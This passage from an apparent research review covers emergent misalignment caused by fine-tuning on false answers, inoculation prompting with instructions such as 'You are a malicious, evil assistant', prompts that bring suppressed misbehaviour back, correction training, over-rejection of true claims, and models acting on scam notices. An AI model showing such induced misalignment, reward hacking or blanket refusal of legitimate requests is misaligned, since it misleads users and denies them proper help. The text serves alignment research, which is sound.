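A habit of guessing probably explains some of the loss of truthfulness. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on correct answers to ordinary trivia, the share of truthful answers fell from 39% to 24%. Part of the larger drop after training on false answers could have had the same cause. But a habit of guessing does not explain why a model would suggest robbing a bank, or why correct advice in the OpenAI experiments left the model aligned while wrong advice on the same questions did not.

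### Training a model to contradict what it knows

A third account attributes the effect to the gap between what the model asserts and what it believes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules. A second model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. In all four fields, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them.

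After training, the models gave wrong answers in free-form writing but still assigned true answers a higher probability than false ones in multiple-choice questions, so the training had changed their written answers more than their beliefs.

These results seem to conflict with the OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, where subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Grading may explain part of the difference, because they classed satirical and absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such answers. GPT-4o may also have recognised most of the subtle errors.

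Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then turned to single facts, choosing 12 recent news events that the model already knew. For each they made two datasets asserting the same false outcome. To write the first, they told a model to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. To write the second, they described a world in which the outcome was true, with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training. A truth probe then gave a margin for each fine-tuned model:

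margin = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts

A positive margin means that the model still represents the true outcome as more true than the false one. Among models trained on the first kind of dataset, misalignment rose almost linearly with this margin (r = 0.96). The second kind produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and most models trained on it had a negative margin, meaning that they represented the false outcome as more true.

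The link with belief is a correlation across a dozen facts, and belief can't fully explain the misalignment, because the two kinds of dataset led to different amounts of it even at the same margin. Their wording also differed enough for a simple word-counting classifier to separate them, so the first kind may have sounded more like someone lying. That would again point to the speaker's character as the explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Such tastes are neither harmful nor false, so belief doesn't easily explain the result.

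The documents that implant a single false claim most successfully may do the least damage elsewhere, so a developer who tested only for misalignment would prefer the dataset that had misinformed the model more. Screening the data would not help much. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and an AI judge looking for harm flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

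### Inoculation prompting

If a model draws conclusions about itself from wrong answers, a developer can try to give it another reason for them. Inoculation prompting does this in three steps:

1. The developer takes the bad training examples and puts an instruction before each one that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. The model trains on the replies as usual, with the instruction in its context.
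3. The developer removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on a harmless problem. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on answers in Spanish written in capitals, with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish." When prompted after training with "Be concise", the model wrote 75% of its answers in capitalised English, which did not appear in the training data. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. In each case the model learnt mainly the habit that the instruction had not mentioned. The effect was weaker with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", where capitalised English fell to 35%.

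The researchers then used the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and the odd tastes. It greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 on all three. For insecure code, an instruction describing code with subtle errors also worked. A similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not work, so the extra text alone did not cause the reduction.

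This may be because an instruction to answer wrongly already makes the wrong answer more likely, so the model has less to learn from training. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.6 with it. The loss is about 3.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If the answer is a single token, the size of the gradient on that token's score is 1 − p, so it falls from 0.98 to 0.40.

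An ordinary adviser who has been told to give wrong answers might do so 85% of the time, close to the bad adviser's 90%. Three wrong answers then raise the probability of a bad adviser from 1% to only 1.2%, and are mostly evidence that the speaker follows instructions.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They taught a model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it spoke German as Bob too. The instruction kept the German from spreading to Bob only if the model already associated Alice with German.

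However, the prompt "You are evil" was noticeably less effective than prompts containing the word "malicious". In a test with a dataset that secretly transmits a love of owls, an instruction to hate owls worked as well as one to love them, but one to love birds did not. At least in that case, the particular word seems to have mattered more than its meaning.

### When the behaviour returns

After inoculation, certain prompts can still trigger the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring it back in their insecure-code models with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write secure code." Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness with three datasets, including "Obvious Lies", a set of wrong answers to trivia questions. Harmless prompts that resembled the training instruction could trigger misalignment, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller,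 but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning.

Two later papers also suggest that prompts related to the training instruction can bring back suppressed behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* used an invented marker token in its instructions. Its model scored 0.21 for misalignment with the default prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine, a word related to the marker. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce activations in the model closer to those produced by the training instruction. A developer could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test.

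For a model trained on misinformation, the most worrying cue would be one that resembles ordinary requests. If the training instruction is "Give a false answer about health", a user who writes "Please don't give me a false answer about health" may trigger a false answer because the wording is so similar.

### Whether the false claim gets in anyway

Preventing training from affecting behaviour in other areas does not necessarily prevent a model from learning the content it was trained on. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models no longer showed much general malice, but without the training instruction they still wrote insecure code, hacked rewards and expressed odd tastes. The researchers suggest that these narrow habits remained because the instruction described only the broad malice. They did not test false factual claims.

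An instruction to give a wrong answer makes falsehoods in general more likely, but it doesn't specify which one. After "Myopia can be cured with", a model given this instruction could answer carrots, eye exercises or magnets, and might give "beetroot" a probability of only 0.01. The loss on that word would still be about 4.6, so training would probably still teach the model to connect beetroot with myopia. An instruction that states the whole false claim could raise the probability to 0.9 and leave almost nothing to learn.

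That may be one reason why the instruction to pretend kept models from believing the claims in Slocum and colleagues' training conversations. But a model that rarely brings up a claim may still have absorbed it. Adding a masked tag to the same researchers' documents left models almost unable to identify the false claim they had been trained on, though they still believed it.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, the researchers instructed a model to assert falsehoods, then deleted the instruction from the data before training. Training on the same data with the instruction left in would test whether inoculation works for factual claims, and the truth probe could show whether the model still learned to treat the false claims as true.

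False claims that a model learns may last longer than the misalignment. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false statements about countries' capitals, then continued with clean data that did not mention those countries. After 2,048 further updates, a Qwen model began its answer with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the matching true statements did suppress the false answers. A model can therefore look well behaved after a hundred or so good examples from another field and still give the wrong capital. Correcting that seems to require examples about the capital itself.

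## Training on corrections and refusals

Model immunization is a way of correcting false claims directly, in which the model practises writing the rejection instead of only reading a warning. (Zheng, in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, uses the same name for something else, pre-training models so that they are hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks.)

### Inoculation in people

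Raza and colleagues borrowed the idea from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced in the 1960s. As *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) explains, an inoculation message starts with a threat, a warning that someone is about to try to persuade people, and then gives them arguments or tools for resisting. An article published by the Pulitzer Center describes the version promoted by Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge. He warns people that they may be manipulated, then shows them a weakened form of the misinformation, strong enough to intrigue but not persuade them.

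Inoculation can target one claim or a technique that many claims share. In AAMC's *Can people be immunized against disinformation*, van der Linden explains that specific facts protect people against a specific falsehood, but that broader protection means showing them weakened examples of the techniques. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that did this with 90-second YouTube video ads. About 5.4 million users saw examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating.

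Model immunization, like the videos, is meant to use practice on known falsehoods to protect against new ones, but its examples are less suited to this. A typical correction denies one claim without naming the technique behind it, so the model would have to infer the technique from many claims.

Psychologists call their method prebunking because they try to reach people before they encounter the misinformation. But pretraining has probably already exposed a model to many versions of a well-known hoax, so training it on corrections is closer to debunking. A warning can also put a person on guard, whereas a training example affects a model only through the loss.

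Exposure to a false claim carries some risk even for people. In *Misinformation*, van der Linden describes the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to judge a claim true if they have come across it before. Resisting false claims also does not guarantee better judgement overall. Kanaan and colleagues cite a study that, according to its title, found that inoculation and accuracy prompts improved people's discernment when combined but not alone.

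*MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* applies the theory to models more literally. Its prompt warns the model that a text may hide malicious intent and includes an analysis of that intent written by a language model. The warning and the analysis are the two parts of an inoculation message, but the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it has to accompany every new text.

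### The training pairs

In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Raza and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 500 false statements, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", each paired with a short refutation. Truthful answers to 100 misleading prompts rose from about 60% to 78%, while accuracy on 100 ordinary trivia questions barely changed, from 85% to 84%.

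In one of their examples, the question was whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips. The original model answered that some people worried about this but that evidence was limited. The fine-tuned model answered no and called the claim a debunked conspiracy theory. The original answer was evasive but did not endorse the claim, so some of the improvement may have come from the model contradicting users more readily, without any change in its factual knowledge.

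For the revised version, Raza and colleagues collected 1,847 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated the political claims "false" or "pants on fire". The others came from sources such as Snopes, AFP Fact Check and Health Feedback. The researchers based each correction on the fact-checkers' explanation because they wanted the model to correct the claim instead of just refusing to discuss the subject. They fine-tuned four chat models by adjusting a small set of added weights, which took about two hours per model on one graphics processor.

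The pairs made up 5% of the training tokens in the main experiment, and truthful question-and-answer pairs made up the rest. If L_pairs and L_truthful are the average losses per trained token on the two kinds of data, the model minimises roughly

L = 0.05 × L_pairs + 0.95 × L_truthful

The false claims add to L_pairs unless the mask excludes them. In the paper's first version, the researchers trained the model to produce the refutation when given the claim as input, which suggests that only the refutation counted. The revised version doesn't describe any masking. If its training software counted every token, then for a pair with a 20-token claim and a 60-token correction, a quarter of the loss terms would train the model to write the claim. Slocum and colleagues measured stronger belief in false claims when the user's messages counted in the loss, so the masking could matter here, although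 none of those messages came with a correction.

Raza and colleagues also answer the objection that developers already make models more truthful by training them on human ratings of their answers. They reply that these ratings reward many qualities besides truthfulness and require people to read a large number of answers. Corrections address false claims directly, and fact-checkers have already done much of the work of producing them. The researchers also argue that clear labels prevent false data from poisoning a model, but the experimental support they cite is a computer-vision study of masked images, which is weak evidence about false claims in text.

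### Results on four models

Raza and colleagues tested each model on TruthfulQA and on a set of false claims that it was supposed to reject. The results with 5% of the tokens from correction pairs were:

| Model | Parameters | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Claims rejected before | Claims rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 38.2 | 47.6 | 41.5% | 68.0% |
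| Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion | 35.1 | 48.3 | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral Instruct | 7 billion | 42.3 | 55.8 | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | 44.7 | 58.2 | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | | 40.1 | 52.5 | 45.8% | 76.0% |

The gains are too large and consistent to be chance. All the rejection rates are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 claims. In a test of that size, each rate would have a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, far less than the average gain of 30 points.

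The researchers also varied the proportion of correction pairs for Mistral and added MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Share of tokens from correction pairs | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3 | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0% | 55.2 |

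They recommend 5% to 10%. Going from 10% to 20% raised rejection by only 1.5 points and left the MMLU score 3.2 points below the original model's. The loss could mean that too many corrections crowd out other knowledge, or that the model becomes more inclined to object when it should choose an answer.

### What the truthful data might explain

The 0% row is the original Mistral model with no further training. Raza and colleagues do not report a model trained only on the truthful data, which made up 19 of every 20 tokens in the main experiment. Part of the gain could come from practice in giving plain, accurate answers, which might make a model less evasive, rather than from the corrections.

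The choice of truthful questions could also matter. For the first version, the researchers cite TruthfulQA as the source of the truthful examples they mixed in. Answering its questions is practice in resisting false claims. If the revised mixture included similar questions, the model would have learned some of the same skill from the truthful data as from the corrections.

The dosage results allow a rough estimate of how much the truthful data contributed. Between doses of 2% and 5%, each extra percentage point of correction pairs raised Mistral's rejection rate by about 4.8 points. Extending that trend back to a zero dose gives a rejection rate of about 55%, compared with 47.5% for the original model. By this estimate, the truthful data accounts for about 7 points of the 31.5-point gain at a 5% dose. The same calculation for TruthfulQA gives a score of 42.5, compared with 42.3 for the original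 model, which suggests that the truthful data contributed almost nothing to the change in that score.

Gains shrink at higher doses, so the true line may be steeper near zero. If so, the truthful data contributed even less. But this estimate comes from two doses tested on one model, and it is valid only if the total amount of training stayed the same. The estimate suggests that the corrections are the more likely cause of most of the gain, but it cannot replace a control.

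The truthful data could also have made the model less truthful. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on correct answers to ordinary trivia, its truthfulness on misleading questions fell. If Raza and colleagues' truthful data had a similar effect, the corrections helped more than it appears from the tables, because they first had to offset that loss.

### True claims and new subjects

Raza and colleagues don't report how often their models reject true claims either. A model that has learnt to recognise falsehoods and one that has learnt to contradict users could both reject 76% of false claims. A model should respond differently to a user who writes that beetroot juice can slightly lower blood pressure than to one who writes that it cures myopia.

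The training mixture does little to teach the model to treat true and false assertions differently. As described, the pairs contain only false claims, and the truthful part consists of questions with answers. A model could therefore lower its loss by objecting to every assertion and answering every question. To prevent this, the mixture would also need true assertions in the same format, with replies that confirm them.

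The other two tests don't settle the matter. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false premise, so a model that says no more often scores higher. MMLU is multiple choice, so it doesn't show how the model would reply to a user who states something true. The researchers themselves warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, even with someone who wants to learn about them.

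Raza and colleagues also tested whether the effect carries over to new subjects. After training on health claims only, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They take this as a sign that the model had partly learnt the language patterns of misinformation, not only the individual claims.

Those figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the model or give its rejection rates before training. If the model originally rejected 50% of the science claims and 50% of the political ones, training helped with both. If it already rejected 65% of the science claims, training on health barely changed its answers about science. Political claims may also be harder, since checking what a politician said about a budget takes facts that a small model may lack. Even if the model clearly improved on both subjects, the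 cause would be unclear, because a habit of contradicting users would carry over to new subjects at least as easily as knowledge of language patterns.

To be useful, the method must work well on new claims. The researchers acknowledge that possible falsehoods are unlimited and that new ones appear faster than any collection can record them. They suggest "booster" training when a new conspiracy theory spreads. They want to restrict the method to claims that experts broadly agree are false. They also note that few fact-checked claims exist in less widely used languages.

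### Correcting an error in the first step

Model immunization assumes that a model can have the knowledge to identify a claim as false but still need training to do so. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this when they gave models illogical requests for medical information. They attribute the results to a tendency to put helpfulness ahead of critical reasoning, even when a model has that knowledge.

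Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested the same weakness in mathematics, where a model's knowledge is easier to check. They took 400 questions and added equations with mistakes a person might make, such as a wrong number or operation. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly in an earlier run without the equations. The equations still reduced accuracy by 13% to 66%, relative to each model's score without them.

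An instruction to correct any errors raised the scores of five of the eight models and lowered those of the other three. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B, whose accuracy fell from 40.7% to 26.8%. With the instruction, it attempted corrections in 51.5% of cases, up from 2.25%, but nearly all of the new corrections were wrong. A small model that learns to object without knowing the right answer could similarly replace a user's mistaken health claim with another false one.

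The researchers then made Llama 3.2 models begin their reasoning with an accurate correction. Accuracy on the questions with false equations doubled for the 11-billion-parameter model and rose by 84% for the 3-billion model and 14% for the 1-billion model. Corrections worked best in the first tenth of the reasoning. Each step becomes context for the next, so a late correction comes after the model has built on the error. A later correction could leave the smallest model less accurate than it was with no help.

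Feng and colleagues used this result to design training data for GPT-4o-mini. They fine-tuned the model on 1,054 examples in which the first reasoning step corrected the user's error.

| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy without false equations | Accuracy with false equations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 85.6% |
| Told to correct errors | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Fine-tuned and told to correct errors | 95.7% | 95.7% |

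Fine-tuning removed almost all the harm from the false equations, while the instruction alone removed little of it. This is good evidence that training a model to respond a certain way can do more than instructing it to. Feng and colleagues emphasise that the final version scored only 0.03% lower with false equations than without them, but its accuracy without them was 2.3 points lower than the original model's.

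Some of that drop may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They tested every version on questions that the original model had already answered correctly once. This favours the original, because it excludes any question that the original got wrong but the fine-tuned model could solve.

The fine-tuned model attempted a correction every time it was given false equations. With the added instruction, 80.4% of these corrections were accurate. The final answers were right more often than that, so the model must sometimes have reached the right answer despite a bad correction, but a user reading the reasoning would still find a wrong correction in about a fifth of cases. The rate at which a model rejects false claims therefore doesn't measure how often it correctly explains why they are false.

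The same gap could affect Raza and colleagues' models. Fact-checkers' explanations often contain details that a small model has not learnt. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made a model less accurate on other questions, even when those facts were true. Training on such corrections might therefore lead a model to write confident rebuttals with invented details.

Like Raza and colleagues' work, Feng and colleagues' test lacks true statements. It compares questions with false equations to questions without them, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would also try to correct an equation that a student had got right.

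### A psychologists' proposal for medical models

In 2026, van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko, a doctoral student at Cambridge, argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that medical models need immunizing against misinformation. They were commenting on a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. Some came from social media, some from real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, and some from 300 simulated cases that doctors had checked. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes the study.

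The models were especially likely to accept a false claim written in authoritative clinical prose. Rephrasing a claim to include a logical fallacy made them less likely to accept it, for most of the fallacies tested. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for false claims that gain credibility from medical vocabulary. A developer who trains a medical model only on hoaxes from social media may therefore be training it on the kind of false claim it is already least likely to accept. Raza and colleagues took their claims from public fact-checks, so their results may not apply to an error in a discharge note.

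Van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommend inoculation prompting rather than training on corrections. In this method, the model is trained on false healthcare claims with a system prompt instructing it to produce misinformation. They expect this to improve the model's understanding of what health misinformation is, making it more likely to answer truthfully or challenge a false claim when it is later prompted to be helpful.

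Both methods are described as vaccination, but they train the model to write opposite things. Raza and colleagues train it on pairs in which the user states a falsehood and the model rejects it. Van der Linden and Kyrychenko propose training the model to write the falsehood itself, so its good behaviour depends on learning to do this only when given an instruction that users will not give.

Earlier experiments support only part of the proposal. Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend kept false claims from becoming beliefs, but this doesn't show that the training helps a model spot other false claims. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models kept the narrow habits they were trained on, and Dubiński and colleagues brought back suppressed behaviour with prompts that resembled the training instruction. A hospital's system prompt telling a model not to produce health misinformation might resemble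 that instruction too.

Either method would put false medical claims into training data on purpose. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* notes that the risk from incorrect training data is particularly hard to manage when developers do not disclose their sources. Raza and colleagues propose keeping the false claims separate from other data until fine-tuning, and tracking each claim from its source to the finished model. This record would let an outside reviewer connect a model's error to a claim in its training data.

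Omar suggests using his team's prompts as a stress test to measure how often a model passes on a false claim and whether its next version does so less often. Researchers could run the test on one model trained with van der Linden and Kyrychenko's method, another trained on corrections and a third trained with neither. They would need to add discharge notes with sound recommendations, because a model that challenged every recommendation would get a perfect score on the false ones.

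## Telling recognition from general distrust

Raza and colleagues measured rejection rates only on false claims, so their results can't show whether the models got better at telling false claims from true ones or just became more likely to reject any claim. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes how to measure the two separately using signal detection theory.

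### Discrimination and response bias

Suppose a model gives each claim a credibility score and accepts the claims that score above a threshold. Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Response bias depends on the threshold. If the threshold is high, the model rejects many claims, both true and false.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, researchers vary the threshold across its whole range and plot the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Changing the threshold moves the model to another point on the same curve, so the AUC stays the same.

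If a model simply accepts or rejects, researchers have one point instead of a curve. Let H be the share of true claims it accepts and F the share of false claims it accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The criterion, c, measures response bias and is positive when the model leans towards rejecting claims. If the scores of true and false claims follow normal curves of equal width, d′ also determines the AUC. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models over 168,000 trials and found unequal widths, so figures calculated this way are approximate.

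In this invented example, a developer tests an original model and two fine-tuned versions on 100 false and 100 true health claims:

| Model | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | d′ | AUC | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 72 | 0.58 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Version A | 80 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.93 | −0.22 |
| Version B | 80 | 40 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Both versions reject 80% of the false claims, but only version A has learnt to recognise them. Version B is no better than the original at telling true claims from false ones and has only raised its threshold for accepting a claim.

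The difference matters more when most claims are true. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, both versions would reject 40 of the false ones. Version A would also reject 95 true claims, and version B would reject 570.

Average credibility ratings don't solve the problem. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) explain in *Re-examining the bad news game* that the gap between the average ratings of true and false items depends on both bias and how well the rater tells them apart. For example, if a model rates every true claim 5 and every false one 4 before training, then 6 and 3 afterwards, the gap triples even though the model separated them perfectly both times.

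Bad News is an online game in which people learn the techniques of misinformation by pretending to spread it. It is one of the best-known applications of the inoculation theory behind model immunization. Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. A later reanalysis with ROC curves found that in all but two experiments, the game had made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

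One of the exceptions compared well-known true headlines with false ones the researchers had made up. The other, from India, used different headlines before and after the game, and the later set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian experiment with 150 people, but varied which set came first. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* used separate data and found more scepticism, with little if any gain in discrimination.

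### Learning to resist everything

Language models can show the same effect after training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by the number of correct answers in it and in the turns that followed, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They trained one version only on examples of resisting wrong answers, and another on a balanced mix of resisting wrong answers and accepting right ones.

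In half of the test conversations, the model had given the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model was wrong and the other speaker was right. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 43% |
| Resisting only | 55% | 19% | 37% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% | 61% |

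Training only on resistance doubled the first score but made the model less accurate overall. A test containing only misinformation could have hidden this drop in accuracy. On such a test, the resisting-only version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the balanced version, with a misinformation rate of 15% compared with 23%. On the test with both kinds of conversation, the resisting-only model scored 32% and the balanced one 75%. In some training runs, the resisting-only model stopped answering questions altogether.

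The researchers could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8-billion-parameter model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative. The model had learnt to compare the two and choose the more likely one. This helps only when the model's existing knowledge favours the right answer, so it would offer little protection against a false claim about a recent event.

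### Acting on a distrusted message

Kanaan and colleagues also tested models on both true and false items, and measured actions as well as ratings. They used 196 false notices, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same invented organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for credentials or payments that resembled familiar scams. The other 117 contained false information about schedules, locations or procedures.

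The model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked it to carry out the action, such as submitting an account number and a one-time code. The model had simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and adding calendar events. The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the model called the tool with complete details, including the content that would cause the loss. In a separate run, they left out the rating question.

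| Model | Harmful actions without the rating question | Harmful actions after rating | Harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower | Legitimate actions after rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they rated 3 or lower, even though a rating that low indicates distrust. However, four of the models were more likely to act on notices they rated higher.

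Leaving out the rating question increased harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. Asking the models to rate credibility therefore made them more careful, so a test that begins with that question can make a model look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

The models acted most often on the false schedules and procedures. Gemini refused every harmful request for credentials or payments, but acted on 48% of the false schedules and procedures despite rating them 1.7 on average. The four open-weight models acted on 93% to 99% of them. Not all of these are clear failures, because a model can't check whether an invented college has moved a class. The researchers also didn't separate actions taken with a warning to the user from those taken without one.

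To find out why the models acted, Kanaan and colleagues changed the user's request. The user now forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best, instead of asking for a particular action. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Among notices with low ratings, they fell from 67% to 27%. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less likely to act in general.

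Changing how suspicious the notices looked had much less effect. Adding spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam lowered the average rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The results were similar for real attacks from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages. The open-weight models acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they rated 3 or lower.

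### Trust in what the user supplies

Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on requests and suitable responses, may partly explain why the user's wording mattered so much. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four open-weight models before and after this training. They gave each model a multiple-choice question and a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer, placed in either the user's turn or the assistant's. They then measured how often the model switched to that wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

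Before instruction tuning, text in the assistant's turn misled all four models most easily. Afterwards, text in the user's turn misled three of them most easily, while Qwen2.5 7B remained more susceptible to the assistant's text. On one set of questions, the untuned Llama 3 8B adopted the false answer 66% of the time when it came from the assistant and 52% when it came from the user. The tuned version adopted it 47% and 77% of the time, respectively.

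Longer misinformation generally narrowed the gap between the two roles. Han and colleagues also added an instruction to ignore the document if it seemed wrong. On the same questions, this cut the rate of false answers by a relative 69% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-4o mini, but had little effect on the open-weight models.

Because all of the paragraphs were false, these results measure how much GPT-4o trusted them, not whether it could tell true paragraphs from false ones. It might also have become less willing to use a correct document. Still, the experiment shows that a model can react differently to the same claim depending on its source. A developer who trains a model to correct claims in users' messages would also need to test it on claims in retrieved documents and in its own earlier replies.

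### What warnings change

A prompt can move a model's threshold even when the prompt contains no information about the item being judged. In an experiment on telling AI-written text from human writing, *Represented but misread* (2026) changed the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. This shifted the threshold in favour of answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under both conditions.

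Kanaan and colleagues measured both AUC and the criterion (c) after adding different messages to a credibility prompt. In the table, a positive change in c means the model became more sceptical.

| Added message | Gemma 2 27B: AUC | Change in c | Llama 3.1 8B: AUC | Change in c | GPT-OSS 20B: AUC | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | – | 0.672 | – | 0.726 | – |
| Unrelated message | 0.679 | +0.14 | 0.671 | +0.28 | 0.710 | +0.37 |
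| Warning only | 0.816 | +0.09 | 0.713 | +0.14 | 0.750 | +0.35 |
| Warning with machine-written examples | 0.683 | +0.12 | 0.674 | +0.31 | 0.759 | +0.38 |
| Warning with fact-checked false examples | 0.827 | −0.02 | 0.675 | −0.28 | 0.707 | +0.04 |

The unrelated message made all three models more sceptical without improving their discrimination. On Llama, the machine-written examples had almost the same effect as the unrelated message. On Gemma, they lowered the ratings of misleading items but lowered those of genuine items even more, so the AUC fell. The warning alone improved Gemma's discrimination with little change in bias.

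However, these figures don't directly measure recognition of falsehood, because the models were comparing genuine information with machine-written stories that an audit had found mostly true or unverifiable. On the 196 notices that were false, the warning and two sets of examples improved the AUC of all five models by 0.02 to 0.20.

That improvement didn't consistently lead to safer actions. Qwen3 14B became better at rating the notices but still acted on at least 97% of the false ones. In the other four models, the warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points compared with an unrelated message. Adding examples to the warning never reduced them further in the main experiment. In an earlier experiment with 20 claims, a worked example helped Gemma 2 27B more than the warning alone. It gave Gemma 2 9B no clear advantage and was less effective than the warning for Llama.

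The warning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. If each action counts as an acceptance, d′ was about 1.8 before the warning and 1.4 after it, a drop small enough to be chance, while the criterion rose from −0.3 to 0.8. By this rough calculation, Gemini acted more safely because it acted less often, and there is no sign that it got better at telling true notices from false ones.

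### Training on refusals

Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse false notices. They used 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the requested action. A control model had the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. They trained each version three times and tested it on 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests.

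| Model | Version | Harmful actions after rating | Legitimate actions after rating | Harmful actions without rating | Legitimate actions without rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Untrained | 0.775 | 0.975 | 0.922 | 0.975 |
| Llama | Control | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Llama | Defended | 0.273 | 0.966 | 0.709 | 0.993 |
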